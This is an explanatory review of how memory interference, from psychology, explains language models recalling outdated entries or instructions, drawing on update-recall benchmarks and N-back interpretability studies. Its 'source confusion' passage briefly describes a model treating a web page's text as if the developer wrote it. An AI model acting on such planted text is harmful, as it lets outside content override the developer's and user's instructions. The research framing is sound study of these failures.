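# When earlier context overrides instructions and values in language models

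## Memory interference and how a language model uses its context

Memory interference occurs when one memory impairs another, usually a similar one learned earlier or later. Psychologists have studied it since the 1890s, and most now regard it as the main cause of forgetting. Large language models make errors that look much the same, in which an old figure, instruction or example shapes the answer instead of the one that now applies.

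Suppose nurses record a patient's blood pressure as 152/95 at eight in the morning, 140/90 at noon and 128/82 at six in the evening. A doctor needs the first reading to know what state the patient arrived in, and the last to choose tonight's dose. All three readings have the same label, "blood pressure", so the label alone isn't enough to find the right one. In *proactive* interference, older material impairs recall of newer material, as when the morning reading makes the evening one harder to recall. *Retroactive* interference is the reverse, as when the evening reading makes the morning one harder to recall.

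The noon reading interferes proactively when the doctor wants the evening figure and retroactively when the doctor wants the morning one. Even a review of the field, *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition* (Kliegl and Bäuml, 2021), swaps the two terms in one sentence of its introduction. Naming the target first avoids this confusion. The target is the item or instruction that should govern the answer. Whatever came before it interferes proactively, and whatever came after it interferes retroactively.

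### The AB-AC design

The AB-AC design measures both kinds of interference. In the version that Kliegl and Bäuml describe, people study a list of word pairs such as house–rent, and then a second list in which some cue words appear again with a new partner, such as house–lease. A is the cue, B its first partner and C its second (some authors write A-D for the second pair). The experimenter then shows "house" and asks for the first partner, "rent", to measure retroactive interference, or the second, "lease", to measure proactive interference.

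People forget some pairs even without interference, so the experimenter also needs control pairs whose cue appeared in only one of the lists. Interference is how much worse people recall the pairs whose cue appeared in more than one list than they recall the control pairs. *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* also counts intrusions, a second sign of interference, in which the person answers with the partner from the wrong list.

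The hospital chart is an AB-AC design with a third reading added. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026), who also use blood pressure as an example, gave 39 language models long lists of this kind. They changed only the question, asking for either the first or the most recent entry.

For the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists worked mostly on retroactive interference. MacLeod's handbook chapter on the history of the subject, *Interference theory*, credits Benton Underwood with changing the field's view in 1957. Underwood pooled the studies he could find in which people learned one or more lists and tried to recall the last one 24 hours later. The more lists they had learned before the last one, the less of it they recalled.

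### Decay or interference

An older explanation of forgetting was decay, meaning that memories fade as time passes. An experiment by Peterson and Peterson (1959) seemed to show this. People heard three consonants and then counted backwards, which kept them from rehearsing. Recall fell from almost perfect after 3 seconds to below 10% after 18 seconds. Keppel and Underwood (1962) then looked at the first few trials separately. On the first trial, people forgot little or nothing, however long they counted. They forgot more on later trials, when they could confuse the new consonants with earlier ones.

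Berman, Jonides and Lewis (2009), in *In Search of Decay in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, compared decay and interference as explanations for forgetting. Their participants saw four words and then judged whether a further word was among them. People typically take 50 to 100 milliseconds longer to reject a word from the previous trial's set than a word they have not seen recently. If memories fade with time, a longer pause between trials should shrink that delay. The pause had a very small effect, and interference had a much larger one.

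Decay over time is hardly an issue for a language model, because a conversation that a user reopens after a month is the same input as it was a minute after the last message. The amount of text between two points in the conversation can matter, and so can the content of that text.

### What a language model reads

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once; the models in Chattaraj and Raj's study had windows of about 8,000 to 2 million tokens. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a conversation does not change them. The model can therefore use information about the current conversation only if that information is in the window.

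Most of that text arrives as messages, each with a role. The developer's system prompt comes first and sets the task and the rules, followed by the user's messages, the model's replies, and the output of tools, such as the contents of a web page or a file. Software joins these messages into one long sequence, with markers showing where each begins and whose it is. Developers train models to rank these sources, usually system over user over tool output, and the models follow this ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, as a learned habit. The markers are themselves tokens, and the model processes a web page with the same arithmetic as the system prompt.

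Models also pick up patterns from the context window, an ability called in-context learning. Given three product reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", a model will label a fourth in the same way, with no change to its weights. Each worked example is called a shot. This ability is useful, but a model can also imitate patterns that the user didn't intend as examples, such as the style of its own last twenty replies, because nothing reliably separates the two.

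### Attention and softmax

The operation that brings earlier text to bear on the next token is attention. At the current position the model computes a list of numbers, the query vector $q$. Every token in the window up to that point has a key vector $k_j$. The score of token $j$ measures how well the two match, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. In the standard form, which *FocuSFT* (2026) sets out, with $d$ for the length of the vectors:

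$$z_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} e^{z_m}}$$

The model then adds up the contents of the tokens in proportion to their weights. It does this many times in parallel in each layer, so no single set of weights determines the answer.

Suppose each of the three blood pressure readings is one token, and a question about the latest reading gives them scores of 1, 1 and 2. Since $e^1$ is about 2.72 and $e^2$ about 7.39, the three exponentials sum to 12.83 and the weights are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The evening reading gets the largest weight, but 42% of the mixture still comes from the two outdated readings.

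If the chart gains seven more old readings, each with a score of 1, the evening reading's weight drops to 0.23 and the old readings together hold 0.77. If the chart instead gains 100 unrelated words, each with a score of 0, the evening reading's weight drops to 0.07 but is still 2.7 times the weight of each old reading. The unrelated words reduce every reading's weight by the same proportion, so they don't change the balance between right and wrong answers as the extra old readings do.

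A higher score can offset the effect of more unrelated words. To get back to a weight of 0.58, the evening reading needs a score of about 5 among the 100 unrelated words and about 7.2 among 1,000. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the general rule that the score lead a target needs grows with the logarithm of the input length, n. With a fixed lead, the target's weight falls in proportion to 1/n. The same paper analyses a replacement for softmax that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, which removes the problem as long as the number of high-scoring tokens stays fixed.

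### Nothing in the window is erased

When a person fails to produce "rent", the experimenter cannot easily tell whether the memory is gone or the person just can't retrieve it. In the 1890s John Bergström timed people as they sorted cards into piles, then moved the piles and had them sort again. They were slower and kept going back to the old places, and he concluded that the old associations were still there and interfering. In 1940, however, Melton and Irwin argued that people partly unlearn a cue's old partner when they learn a new one. Barnes and Underwood (1959) tried to separate the two possibilities by letting people give both partners, so that they didn't have to choose between them. As people learned the second list, they produced fewer partners from the first, which looked like real memory loss.

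With a language model, the experimenter knows that the reading of 152/95 stays in the window, unaltered, after 128/82 arrives, and that attention can reach both. A failure must therefore come from how the model selects material or how it uses what it has selected. The errors that Chattaraj and Raj collected fit this. Fewer than 1% were entries that appeared nowhere in the input, and in most of the rest the model gave an entry from the wrong point in the list or gave no entry.

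Keeping everything can also hurt recall. People can partly let go of outdated material, and when an experimenter tells them to forget one list, they recall the next one better. Wang and Sun write in *Unable to Forget* (2025), a study of overwritten entries in models, that people's recall typically levels off as interference increases because they can unbind old associations, and that models lack this protection.

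Earlier text does not always remain available to the model. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software around the model may cut the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, and whatever the summary omits is lost. Some newer designs also replace part of softmax attention with linear attention, which saves memory by compressing earlier text into a fixed-size state but can lose detail.

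### Five candidate mechanisms

Researchers have repeatedly described five faults that could make a model select or use the wrong material, and more than one may contribute to the same failure. They are hard to tell apart with ordinary inputs because adding a hundred old readings, for example, makes the context longer and also adds entries that the model could confuse with the right one. An experiment has to change one factor while holding the others constant.

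Cue overload means that the more items share a cue, the less well the cue retrieves any one of them. Gardiner (1983), in *Tests of the generality of the cue-overload principle*, traces the idea to Watkins and Watkins in 1975 and notes that it doesn't explain how the overload occurs. Gardiner's experiments showed that the strength of the link between cue and item matters as well as the number of items. Zhang, Tang and Liu (2025), in *Retrieval Competition in Proactive Interference*, restate a formula from a well-known model of human memory, in which the chance of retrieving an item is its strength divided by the total strength of all the candidates. If strength is written as $e^{z}$, this formula is softmax. The similarity is only mathematical, and the formula doesn't fully explain recall even in people. Zhang and colleagues had 62 students learn words paired with pictures. When a picture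 had already appeared with another word, immediate recall of the newer word was about ten percentage points lower, whether the students had studied the older pairs once or three times. The students were free to give both words, which reduces the competition. For language models, cue overload predicts that similar competitors do more harm than the same amount of unrelated text.

*LaPA²* (2025) defines **attention dilution** as the steady fall in the total attention weight on a fixed stretch of text as the sequence grows. If all tokens have similar attention scores on average, a system prompt of 100 tokens gets 10% of the attention in a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 0.1% in one of 100,000. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find documents in inputs of around a million tokens to this effect. *FocuSFT* also uses the term for attention that goes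 to tokens because they are at the very beginning or end of the input, whether or not they are relevant. If dilution causes failures, length alone should hurt performance, even when the added text resembles nothing that the model needs.

**Source confusion.** People often remember what they learned but misremember where it came from. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed people slides of a car accident. Some people saw a yield sign and were later asked a question that mentioned a stop sign. Many then chose the stop sign as the one they had seen. When McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) instead had people choose between the original sign and a new one, leaving out the suggested sign, the impairment disappeared. MacLeod describes the original effect as a confusion between two sources. A model would make a similar error if it treated a sentence in a web page as if the developer had written it. If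 source confusion is the cause, text that resembles a trusted source will override other text, and changing the style or role markers will change the outcome even when the request stays the same.

On the **evidence accumulation** account, the model estimates what behaviour the present context calls for, and each example shifts the estimate. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 against a user wanting answers in French, and each earlier reply in French is twice as likely if the user does want French. Ten such replies multiply the odds by 1,024 and bring them to about even, provided each counts as independent evidence. If this account is right, consistent examples should add up, because ten replies in French all support the same behaviour, whereas ten different old blood pressure readings compete with one another.

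**Goal neglect** is psychologists' term for failing to act on a task's rule despite being able to repeat it correctly. A model would show the same failure if it could state a rule at the point in the conversation where it was breaking it. Asking the model to state the rule is a way to test this, but the question is also a new cue and may bring back a rule that had played no part in the previous reply. A model that drifts into French, correctly reports that its instructions require English, and then continues in French is therefore a clearer case than one that switches back to English when asked.

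## Recalling the latest of many updates

Wang and Sun extended the problem of finding the latest blood pressure reading to hundreds of entries with the same key, or label. Many models fail the test on inputs far shorter than their context windows.

### Up to 400 updates for each key

In *Unable to Forget*, models read a stream of pairs such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger". The 46 keys were categories, each with 400 possible words. Every key received the same number of updates, which ranged from 3 to 400 across tests. The order was random, except that no key appeared twice in a row. The prompt listed the keys before the stream and ended with a request for the current word for all 46. The score was the share of keys for which the model gave the most recent word.

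Random order makes the right answers easier to find because it places them near the end of the stream. Each key recurs throughout the stream, so its last entry is on average no more than about 45 pairs from the end, even in a stream of 18,400 pairs.

Accuracy still fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 to 20 updates lowered accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 200. Models with 50 to 150 billion parameters started with perfect scores, and all but one of them fell to zero by 400 updates. Larger models generally declined more slowly.

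Most wrong answers were old entries for the right key. With few updates, errors were rare and came from just before the last entry. As the number of updates grew, they came from further back. In a third stage, accuracy was close to zero, and models favoured the earliest entries but also gave more answers that had never appeared as entries. The 2025 paper treats these invented answers as the defining feature of this stage, whereas a later workshop version of *Unable to Forget* gives more weight to the bias towards the earliest entries.

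When the updates instead came in sequence, with all those for the first key, then all those for the second, and so on, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold that varied by model and then dropped almost to zero. According to *PI-LLM Bench*, the page where Wang and Sun publish their test data, most models below 600 billion parameters fail in this order after 50 to 100 updates, in fewer than 25,000 tokens. They say random order is often easier because the last entries are then near the end of the input. With 100 updates per key in sequence, 4,500 pairs about other keys follow the last entry for the first key. The text after the target may therefore contribute to the sudden collapse, along with the old entries before it.

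Longer entries also reduce accuracy. Wang and Sun joined several words into one entry, as in "AppleOrangeBanana", and gave each key 20 updates. Every model's accuracy was below 40% with ten words per entry, and nearly all were below 5% with forty. People also remember fewer long words than short ones. Wang and Sun conclude that the number of updates, the number of keys and the length of entries all use up one limited capacity.

 

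Interference probably doesn't explain all of this, because an answer counts only if the whole string is right. A model that copies each word correctly 90% of the time gets ten words in a row right only 35% of the time. Twenty entries of forty words also require 800 words, but the category has only 400, so the entries must share words. A model copying one entry can then switch to another partway through.

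### Length or competition

To separate the effects of interference and input length, Wang and Sun fixed the input at 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each and varied only how many keys the model had to report. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right when asked for two keys and less than 5% right when asked for all 46, a difference that input length can't explain.

Cue overload can't explain it either. Each key had as many old entries when Maverick reported two keys as when it reported 46, and with two it almost always found the latest of at least 125 entries. Only the number of answers it had to track and produce changed. Wang and Sun suggest that the keys compete for a shared pool of resistance to interference. The model might also lose its place in a long answer, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

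Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, made a cleaner comparison by asking for one variable at a time and using unrelated lines to keep the length equal. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, was nearly perfect when nothing had overwritten the entry, but did worse at the same length as the number of old entries rose. In 331 of its 333 errors, it gave an old entry for the right variable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and several models of about 70 billion parameters coped with more updates but still made errors at 64 old entries, although they answered every prompt of the same length correctly when nothing had been overwritten. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) likewise attributes most of the decline in long-context retrieval as length grows to competing items.

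### First entry or latest entry

Chattaraj and Raj tested 39 models on recalling the first entry for a key as well as the latest, in a paper now titled *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*. Their stream opens with one entry for each of 46 keys, followed by 3 to 300 updates per key in mixed order.

The averages below combine the paper's separate figures for six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and 33 other models.

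| Updates per key | First entry correct | Latest entry correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 94% | 68% |
| 50 | 96% | 45% |
| 100 | 73% | 9% |
| 200 | 46% | 8% |
| 300 | 25% | 3% |

Chattaraj and Raj also score each model on each task by the area under its accuracy curve on a logarithmic scale. A perfect model would get about 188. All 39 models scored higher on the first entry, by 69.5 points on average. This is a very large effect, 1.73 times the standard deviation of the gap across models (d = 1.73).

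The sequences are identical, but they may still make the first entries easier to recall. All 46 first entries are together at the start, one per key, so a model can answer by copying the opening block. The latest entries are scattered among old entries for other keys. A sequence that also ended with one update for each key would be a fairer test, and might narrow the gap.

When models got the latest entry wrong, 56% of the errors were other entries of the same key and 42% were missing answers. For the first entry, the shares were 46% and 51%. Only 8.6% of the missing answers for the latest entry came with an explicit statement that the model couldn't determine the answer, and none of those for the first entry did.

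Chattaraj and Raj infer that there are two separate mechanisms, partly because a model's score on recalling first entries hardly predicts its score on recalling the latest ones (a correlation of 0.21). The six reasoning models lower the correlation considerably, since most of them did very well on first entries and very badly on the latest ones. Among the other 33 models, the paper's scores give a correlation of about 0.48, which suggests that the two abilities are related.

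Some of the paper's figures for individual models are unreliable. Five of the ten models in its table of best and worst performers aren't among the 39 models. That table also lists OpenAI's o1 at 86% accuracy on first entries at 300 updates, but the detailed results list it at 100%. GPT-5's summary score is too high for a model whose accuracy drops to 38% at 300 updates.

### When the whole answer goes wrong

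o1 found every latest entry after three updates and none after ten. Choosing at random among the eleven entries for each key would have got about four of the 46 right, so a score of zero points to a systematic error. At 300 updates o1 wrote that it had tracked every update carefully, then gave the 176th update for "visual art". All six reasoning models scored zero from 50 updates onwards.

Chattaraj and Raj also report that with 200 or more updates, latest-entry accuracy tended to be either above 85% or below 5%. If entries competed for recall only with other entries for the same key, most runs should have fallen in between. This split and Maverick's near-perfect result on two keys suggest that a model often handles the whole list well or badly at once. The bad runs may happen because the model starts reading from the wrong part of the stream.

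Other results on reasoning are less negative. In three of four comparisons by Wang and Sun, the reasoning version of a model did no better than the ordinary one, but it didn't fail completely. Guo and colleagues asked for one variable and found that brief reasoning helped Qwen. With 256 old entries, GPT-4o gave an old entry on 32 of 36 prompts even when it reasoned first, while GPT-5 and Google's Gemini answered all 36 correctly.

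### A cue-overload calculation

A small calculation shows why competition alone can produce a steady decline. This is a teaching model, much simpler than any real one. Suppose *n* entries share a key, and the latest has an attention score that is higher by *g* than the score of each of the others, which are all equal. Suppose also that the chance of giving an entry equals its attention weight. Softmax then gives the chance of a correct answer as

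$$P = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-g}}$$

With g = 4, P is 96% for 3 entries, 65% for 30 and 15% for 300. Each old entry has about 0.018 times the target's weight, so the 299 old entries in a list of 300 together have about 5.5 times its weight.

P follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of old entries, and the middle of the curve is almost straight. Between 80% and 20%, each doubling of the old entries lowers P by about 15 percentage points, so a researcher who measured mainly this stretch would see a log-linear decline. A model that went from 100% to zero over Wang and Sun's range of 3 to 400 updates would lose a similar average of about 14 points per doubling.

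Chattaraj and Raj found that average latest-entry accuracy fell by 36 points between 50 and 100 updates, which is more than this formula can explain. If the target's lead is fixed, doubling the number of updates lowers accuracy by at most about 17 points, and averaging over models with different leads can't make the drop steeper. Either the target's lead shrinks as updates accumulate, or something besides competition causes errors, such as the failures of whole answers described above.

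A fixed lead in attention score becomes too small as the number of competitors grows. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) demonstrates this with a network that reads tables of cards. When the sharpness of its attention was fixed at the best value for 8 cards, the network failed on tables of 48 or more, and with the best value for 32 cards it failed at 256 or more. When sharpness increased with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs, the network worked at every size up to 364 cards.

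The formula also treats all old entries as equal. Guo and colleagues found that Qwen gave the most recent old entry more often than it would if it chose evenly among old entries. The formula also ignores correlated clusters of competitors, which *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (2026) analyses.

Equating attention weight with the chance of an answer is an even bigger simplification. At 300 entries, the target still has 55 times the weight of any single rival, so under this simplification a model that always gave the most probable answer would be right every time. Chattaraj and Raj set their models to do this, and the models still failed. The one-layer model of Guo and colleagues relies on the same simplification and shows the same effect: several old entries together outweigh the current one. The next section covers what happens inside full-sized models.

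### Does a larger model help?

The two main studies had different results on the effect of model size. In a regression on 30 models, Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted proactive interference better, while the length of the context window made no difference. Size and window length together explained 26% of the variation. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the variation in first-entry scores but only 6% in latest-entry scores, and the latest-entry result was not statistically significant.

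The choice of models probably explains much of this. Wang and Sun included only open, non-reasoning models in their regression. Chattaraj and Raj included reasoning models, all of which were poor at recalling the latest entries and several of which were very large by their estimates. They also had to estimate the sizes of closed models, and they list GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano at 2.5 trillion parameters each, which is implausible for models sold as different sizes.

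Meta publishes the size of its Llama models, so they make a better test of whether size matters. Their latest-entry scores rise from 1 at 1 billion parameters to 57 at 8 billion and between 87 and 100 at 70 to 90 billion, then fall to 57 at 405 billion, so size seems to help up to a point. *Lost with a Map* (2026) also found, across eight models, that larger ones more often chose the valid entry when given an old and an updated one.

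The studies also disagree about how often models invent entries. Wang and Sun give no figures but saw more invented entries when there were many updates. In Chattaraj and Raj's study, they were less than 1% of errors, and Guo and colleagues found none among Qwen's 333 errors. The definitions may differ, since Wang and Sun count any answer missing from the update history as invented, while Chattaraj and Raj have separate categories for entries from other keys and for incomplete answers.

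### Is the limit architectural?

Chattaraj and Raj describe proactive interference as a limit of the transformer, the attention-based design of all 39 models. Their results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 are evidence against this. It scored 178 on first entries and 170 on latest ones, and at 300 updates it gave 72% of the latest entries correctly, compared with an average of 3%. Its score on latest entries, unlike GPT-5's, agrees with the accuracies in the paper.

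The seven models best at recalling the latest entries were all Claude models, including the small Claude 3.5 Haiku. If transformers can differ this much, training or design choices within the transformer family must matter a great deal. Opus 4.5 still declined from 100% to 72%, so the architecture may make the task hard, though not impossible.

A study of transformers alone can't show that other designs would do better. *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* (2025) found that Mamba and RWKV, two designs that use linear attention, forgot in a more human-like pattern than transformers but retained less overall. Chattaraj and Raj propose comparing checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, to find out whether the asymmetry is learned.

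### Comparison with people

People also keep traces of what they have replaced. Oberauer and Vockenberg (2009), in *Updating of working memory*, had people remember letters or patterns in several positions and replace them up to 20 times per trial. People updated a position faster when a replaced item returned to its old position than when it appeared in a different one, so the old link between item and position had survived.

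Wang and Sun cite *Removal of Information from Working Memory* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Oberauer, 2013) for the plateau in people's recall. Ecker and colleagues developed a way to measure the removal of outdated items separately from other parts of updating. Such removal could produce a plateau like the one Wang and Sun describe.

How people would do on the 46-key test is less certain. *PI-LLM Bench* gives human accuracy as above 99% and refers to the paper for the protocol, but the paper doesn't describe one. That matters a lot because someone with a printed list could work backwards from the end and find every answer, while someone who heard the list once would have to keep 46 changing entries in mind. A model has the whole text available, so the printed list is the closer comparison, and it makes the models' failures look worse.

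The asymmetry between first and latest entries also seems to be reversed in people. Chattaraj and Raj note that in the experiments most like theirs, people usually have more trouble recalling the older item paired with a cue, so retroactive interference is stronger than proactive interference. This depends on the delay, the similarity of the material and how well people learned it. Underwood's pooled studies showed that proactive interference can become strong after 24 hours. Chattaraj and Raj tested no people themselves. They suggest that early tokens gain influence in a transformer because every later token can attend to them, but they haven't checked this by measuring attention.

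### Conversations and newer models

Most users don't type lists of category words. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, built ICF-Bench, a set of about 2,000 conversations in which a model has to disregard some earlier information and keep using the rest. Models did well when they had nothing to disregard, but much worse when they had to disregard part of the conversation. Better memory in the first case did not lead to better selective forgetting in the second, and the effect of context length varied with the scenario.

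Multiple-choice questions can hide a model's tendency to recall outdated information. On the part of ICF-Bench about changing preferences, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate with free answers and multiple choice, but old preferences made up 82% of its errors in free answers and 29% in multiple choice.

Another test, in the paper's own dialogues, moved a reminder of an old preference closer to the question. Qwen then answered with the old preference 37% of the time, up from 15%, even though the reminder was explicitly worded to show that the preference was no longer current. GPT-4o never answered with the old preference in either version. This is retroactive interference because the reminder comes after the current preference, even though it repeats an older one.

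Newer models handle moderately complicated changes well. When Guo and colleagues revised the constraints in purchasing and scheduling problems, four reasoning models each chose the best action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. Much longer histories still caused many errors. In logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, with nine more replies cut off at the output limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt simply gave the final state.

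These logs test more than recall of the latest entry, because each move depends on earlier ones. A single mistake in working through them can make the answer wrong even if the model never confuses an old entry with a new one. In a smaller set of 17 logs, some operations took effect only when a later line confirmed them. Opus 4.8 got 12 right, compared with 16 when each effect appeared on the line where it happened.

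## Finding the right item and still answering wrongly

When a model gives an outdated entry, it may have attended to the wrong entry, or it may have found the right one but lost that information before answering. Measuring how recall falls as updates accumulate can't distinguish these two causes. To separate them, Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, examined the internals of 15 models using a simpler task with letters.

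### The N-back task

In the N-back task, people see letters one at a time and say whether each is the same as the letter N places earlier. Suppose N is 2 and the sequence is k, r, t, m, r. The letter two places before the last r is t, so the correct answer is "no match". But r also appeared three places earlier. Psychologists call a letter that matches at the wrong distance a lure. People wrongly answer "match" most often on lures, because they remember the letter but confuse its position.

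The target here is t, and the earlier r interferes proactively. In k, t, r, r, the lure comes after the target and interferes retroactively.

If 8 of 24 letters are matches, a model that always answers "no match" is right two-thirds of the time. Gong therefore used a measure called sensitivity, or d'. It compares the hit rate H, the share of true matches that get the answer "match", with the false-alarm rate F, the share of non-matches that get the same answer:

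$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. With 81% hits and 23% false alarms, d' is 0.88 + 0.74, or about 1.6. If a model answers "match" equally often in both cases, d' is 0.

### Two accounts of the errors

On the precision account, attention can't focus sharply enough on the letter N places back, so neighbouring letters get some of the weight. Gong and Zhang (2024) proposed this in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* after training very small transformers on the task. Each had one layer and one attention head, the unit that computes one set of attention weights. As N grew, attention spread more widely and accuracy fell.

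According to the interference account, attention finds the target, but content from other letters mixes in and corrupts the answer. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* that pretrained models hold several items in overlapping representations, and that suppressing some of this content improves performance.

Both accounts predict errors on lures. They differ on where attention goes when the model is wrong, and on whether sharpening attention or removing the competing content should help more.

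### Testing 15 models

Gong tested seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and four Qwen2.5 models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt had a one-sentence instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence of 24 letters, four of which were lures. The text showed the correct answer after each earlier letter, so one mistake couldn't lead to the next.

Median d' fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4. At N = 2, models typically answered "match" to 79% of the lures next to the target's position, but to 4% of other non-matches.

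A model can score low without having trouble retrieving letters. In Hu and Lewis (2024), *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Qwen 1.5 14B received instructions and examples for 2-back but compared each letter with the one just before it throughout. Gemma 2 27B started correctly but switched to this easier task about halfway through. It gave more answers to the easier task when Hu and Lewis put more of them into its history, as the evidence accumulation account predicts. In Gong's study, the rule that best fitted a model's answers was the correct one in 76 of 90 cases. The exceptions were all small models at N = 4 or more.

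### Where attention goes on misses

Gong ran each model on two sequences that differed only in the target letter, so that the correct answer was "match" for one and "no match" for the other. Gong then copied the output of one head at a time from one run into the other to measure how much that head affected the answer. Finally, Gong checked whether the five most important heads gave the target's line at least as much attention as the lines just before and after it.

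When a model missed a true match, these heads usually still attended to the target. They attended elsewhere on only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. On 41–57% of misses, they attended to the target but their output already pointed to the wrong answer. On another 27–43%, their output pointed to the right answer but later layers did not preserve it.

These figures are medians, and the largest model doesn't fit them. In Qwen2.5-14B, the main heads were off target on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so the top five may not include the ones that find the target, but that would need testing. The criterion is also lenient, since it compares the target only with its two neighbours.

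### Attention to the lure

In 91–96% of lure errors, by contrast, a neighbouring line got more attention than the target, as the precision account predicts.

Gong attributes this to the heads searching for the current letter rather than for a position. That letter is at the target on a true match and at the lure on a lure trial. The heads were also on target for only about 25% of the non-matches that models answered correctly, so attending elsewhere doesn't by itself cause an error. Comparing lure trials the model got wrong with those it got right would be a stronger test.

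To reject a lure, a model needs information about how far back the matching letter was. Gong looked for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Both the probe and the models' own preference for "match" were scored by the chance that a random true match ranks above a random lure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' preference scored a median of 0.63 at N = 2 and 0.58 at N = 3, while the probe scored 1.00 and 0.98. Even when a model wrongly answered "match" to a lure, the probe typically classified the lure correctly, in 95% of cases at N = 2 and 86% at N = 3. For Qwen2.5-14B, the probe was also right on at least 95% of such errors.

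A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it, so Gong also changed the models' internal activity. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, likewise treats whether a component is necessary and whether a probe can read information from it as separate kinds of evidence.

### Sharper attention or less distraction

Dividing attention scores by a number below 1 widens the gaps between them and sharpens attention. For the three blood pressure readings with scores of 1, 1 and 2, dividing by 0.67 raises the evening reading's weight from 0.58 to 0.69. Gong did this to the top three heads.

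To remove distracting content, Gong found the part of the internal activity that encodes which letter a token is. Gong then removed half of that part from every earlier letter except the target, at every layer, and left the rest of the activity unchanged.

| Change to the model | Median change in d' |
| --- | --- |
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten the top three heads | −0.32 |
| Remove half of the distractors' letter content | +0.60 |
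| Remove the same amount of random content | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter content | −1.54 |
| Replace the output of the top ten heads with its average | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads | 0.00 |

Removing distractor content helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. At N = 2 and 3, the median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while hits went from 81% to 83%. When Gong instead changed the sharpness of every attention head at once, slightly flatter attention was best in 19 of 30 cases and sharper attention in only two.

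### A signal-and-noise formula

Gong explains the difference with a simple model of the decision. Let S be how far apart the true comparison puts matches and non-matches on the scale that the model decides on. Distractors change this gap by β, which is negative when lures push non-matches towards "match". They also add noise with variance $\sigma_D^2$, and everything else adds noise with variance $\sigma_z^2$. If an experimenter removes a fraction α of the distractor content, then

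$$d'(\alpha) = \frac{S + (1-\alpha)\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

Removing distractor content therefore helps by both widening the gap and reducing the noise. Suppose S is 2.5, β is −0.5 and both variances are 1. Removing half of the distractor content then raises d' from 1.41 to 2.01.

Sharpening a few heads can remove only the distractor content that those heads bring in. If that is 5% of the total, d' rises to 1.47, a gain of 0.05. These illustrative numbers reproduce both of Gong's medians, though other numbers would too. The formula also predicts that removing all the distractor content helps most, but in the experiment this gave a gain of only 0.46, which Gong does not explain.

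The argument about sharpening holds only if the heads already attend mostly to the target. On lure errors they don't, and sharpening can make things worse because it gives more weight to whatever already has the highest score. The small gain from sharpening is therefore good evidence against blurred attention, but it doesn't rule out attention concentrated on the wrong letter.

Removing a distractor's letter content may also change where attention goes. The model computes each token's key vector from the same activity, so a head that selects for r should attend less to an r whose letter content has been removed. Some of the 0.60 gain may therefore come from better selection. The procedure also requires the experimenter to know which letter is the target, so it can test the cause but isn't a usable remedy.

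### Why one layer is not enough

The precision account does describe a limit in the one-layer models for which Gong and Zhang proposed it. These models output a weighted average of letters, and with fixed weights no simple readout of that average can determine whether two particular letters are the same. The comparison has to happen in the attention weights, which are divided among all the letters. In a two-layer model, the first layer can copy the target letter to the current position, and the second can compare it with the current letter.

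In Gong's experiments, d' fell from 2.67 to 2.15 between N = 1 and N = 6 in one-layer models, but stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 in two-layer models with learned position codes. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on a related task in which it had to keep two stored symbols apart and update each only when told to, and it got every answer right. Transformers can therefore learn to control which stored item determines the response, if the training task requires it. The pretrained models in Gong's study had at least six layers, so having too few layers doesn't explain their errors.

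### Larger and newer models

GPT-2 dates from 2019, Pythia from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, and all 15 models are small by current standards. Within this range, larger models gained more from removing distractors. Removing them raised Qwen2.5-14B's d' at N = 3 from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than its unaided score at N = 2. This suggests that interference doesn't disappear with size, at least up to 14 billion parameters.

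A larger model can do the basic task well. When Hu and Lewis asked Llama 3.1 70B to write out the earlier letter before judging whether it matched, it wrote the right letter 99% of the time at N = 2 and 93% at N = 3. This may be due to the model's size or to the format, since writing the letter down separates finding it from comparing it, while Gong's models had to do both before producing a single symbol.

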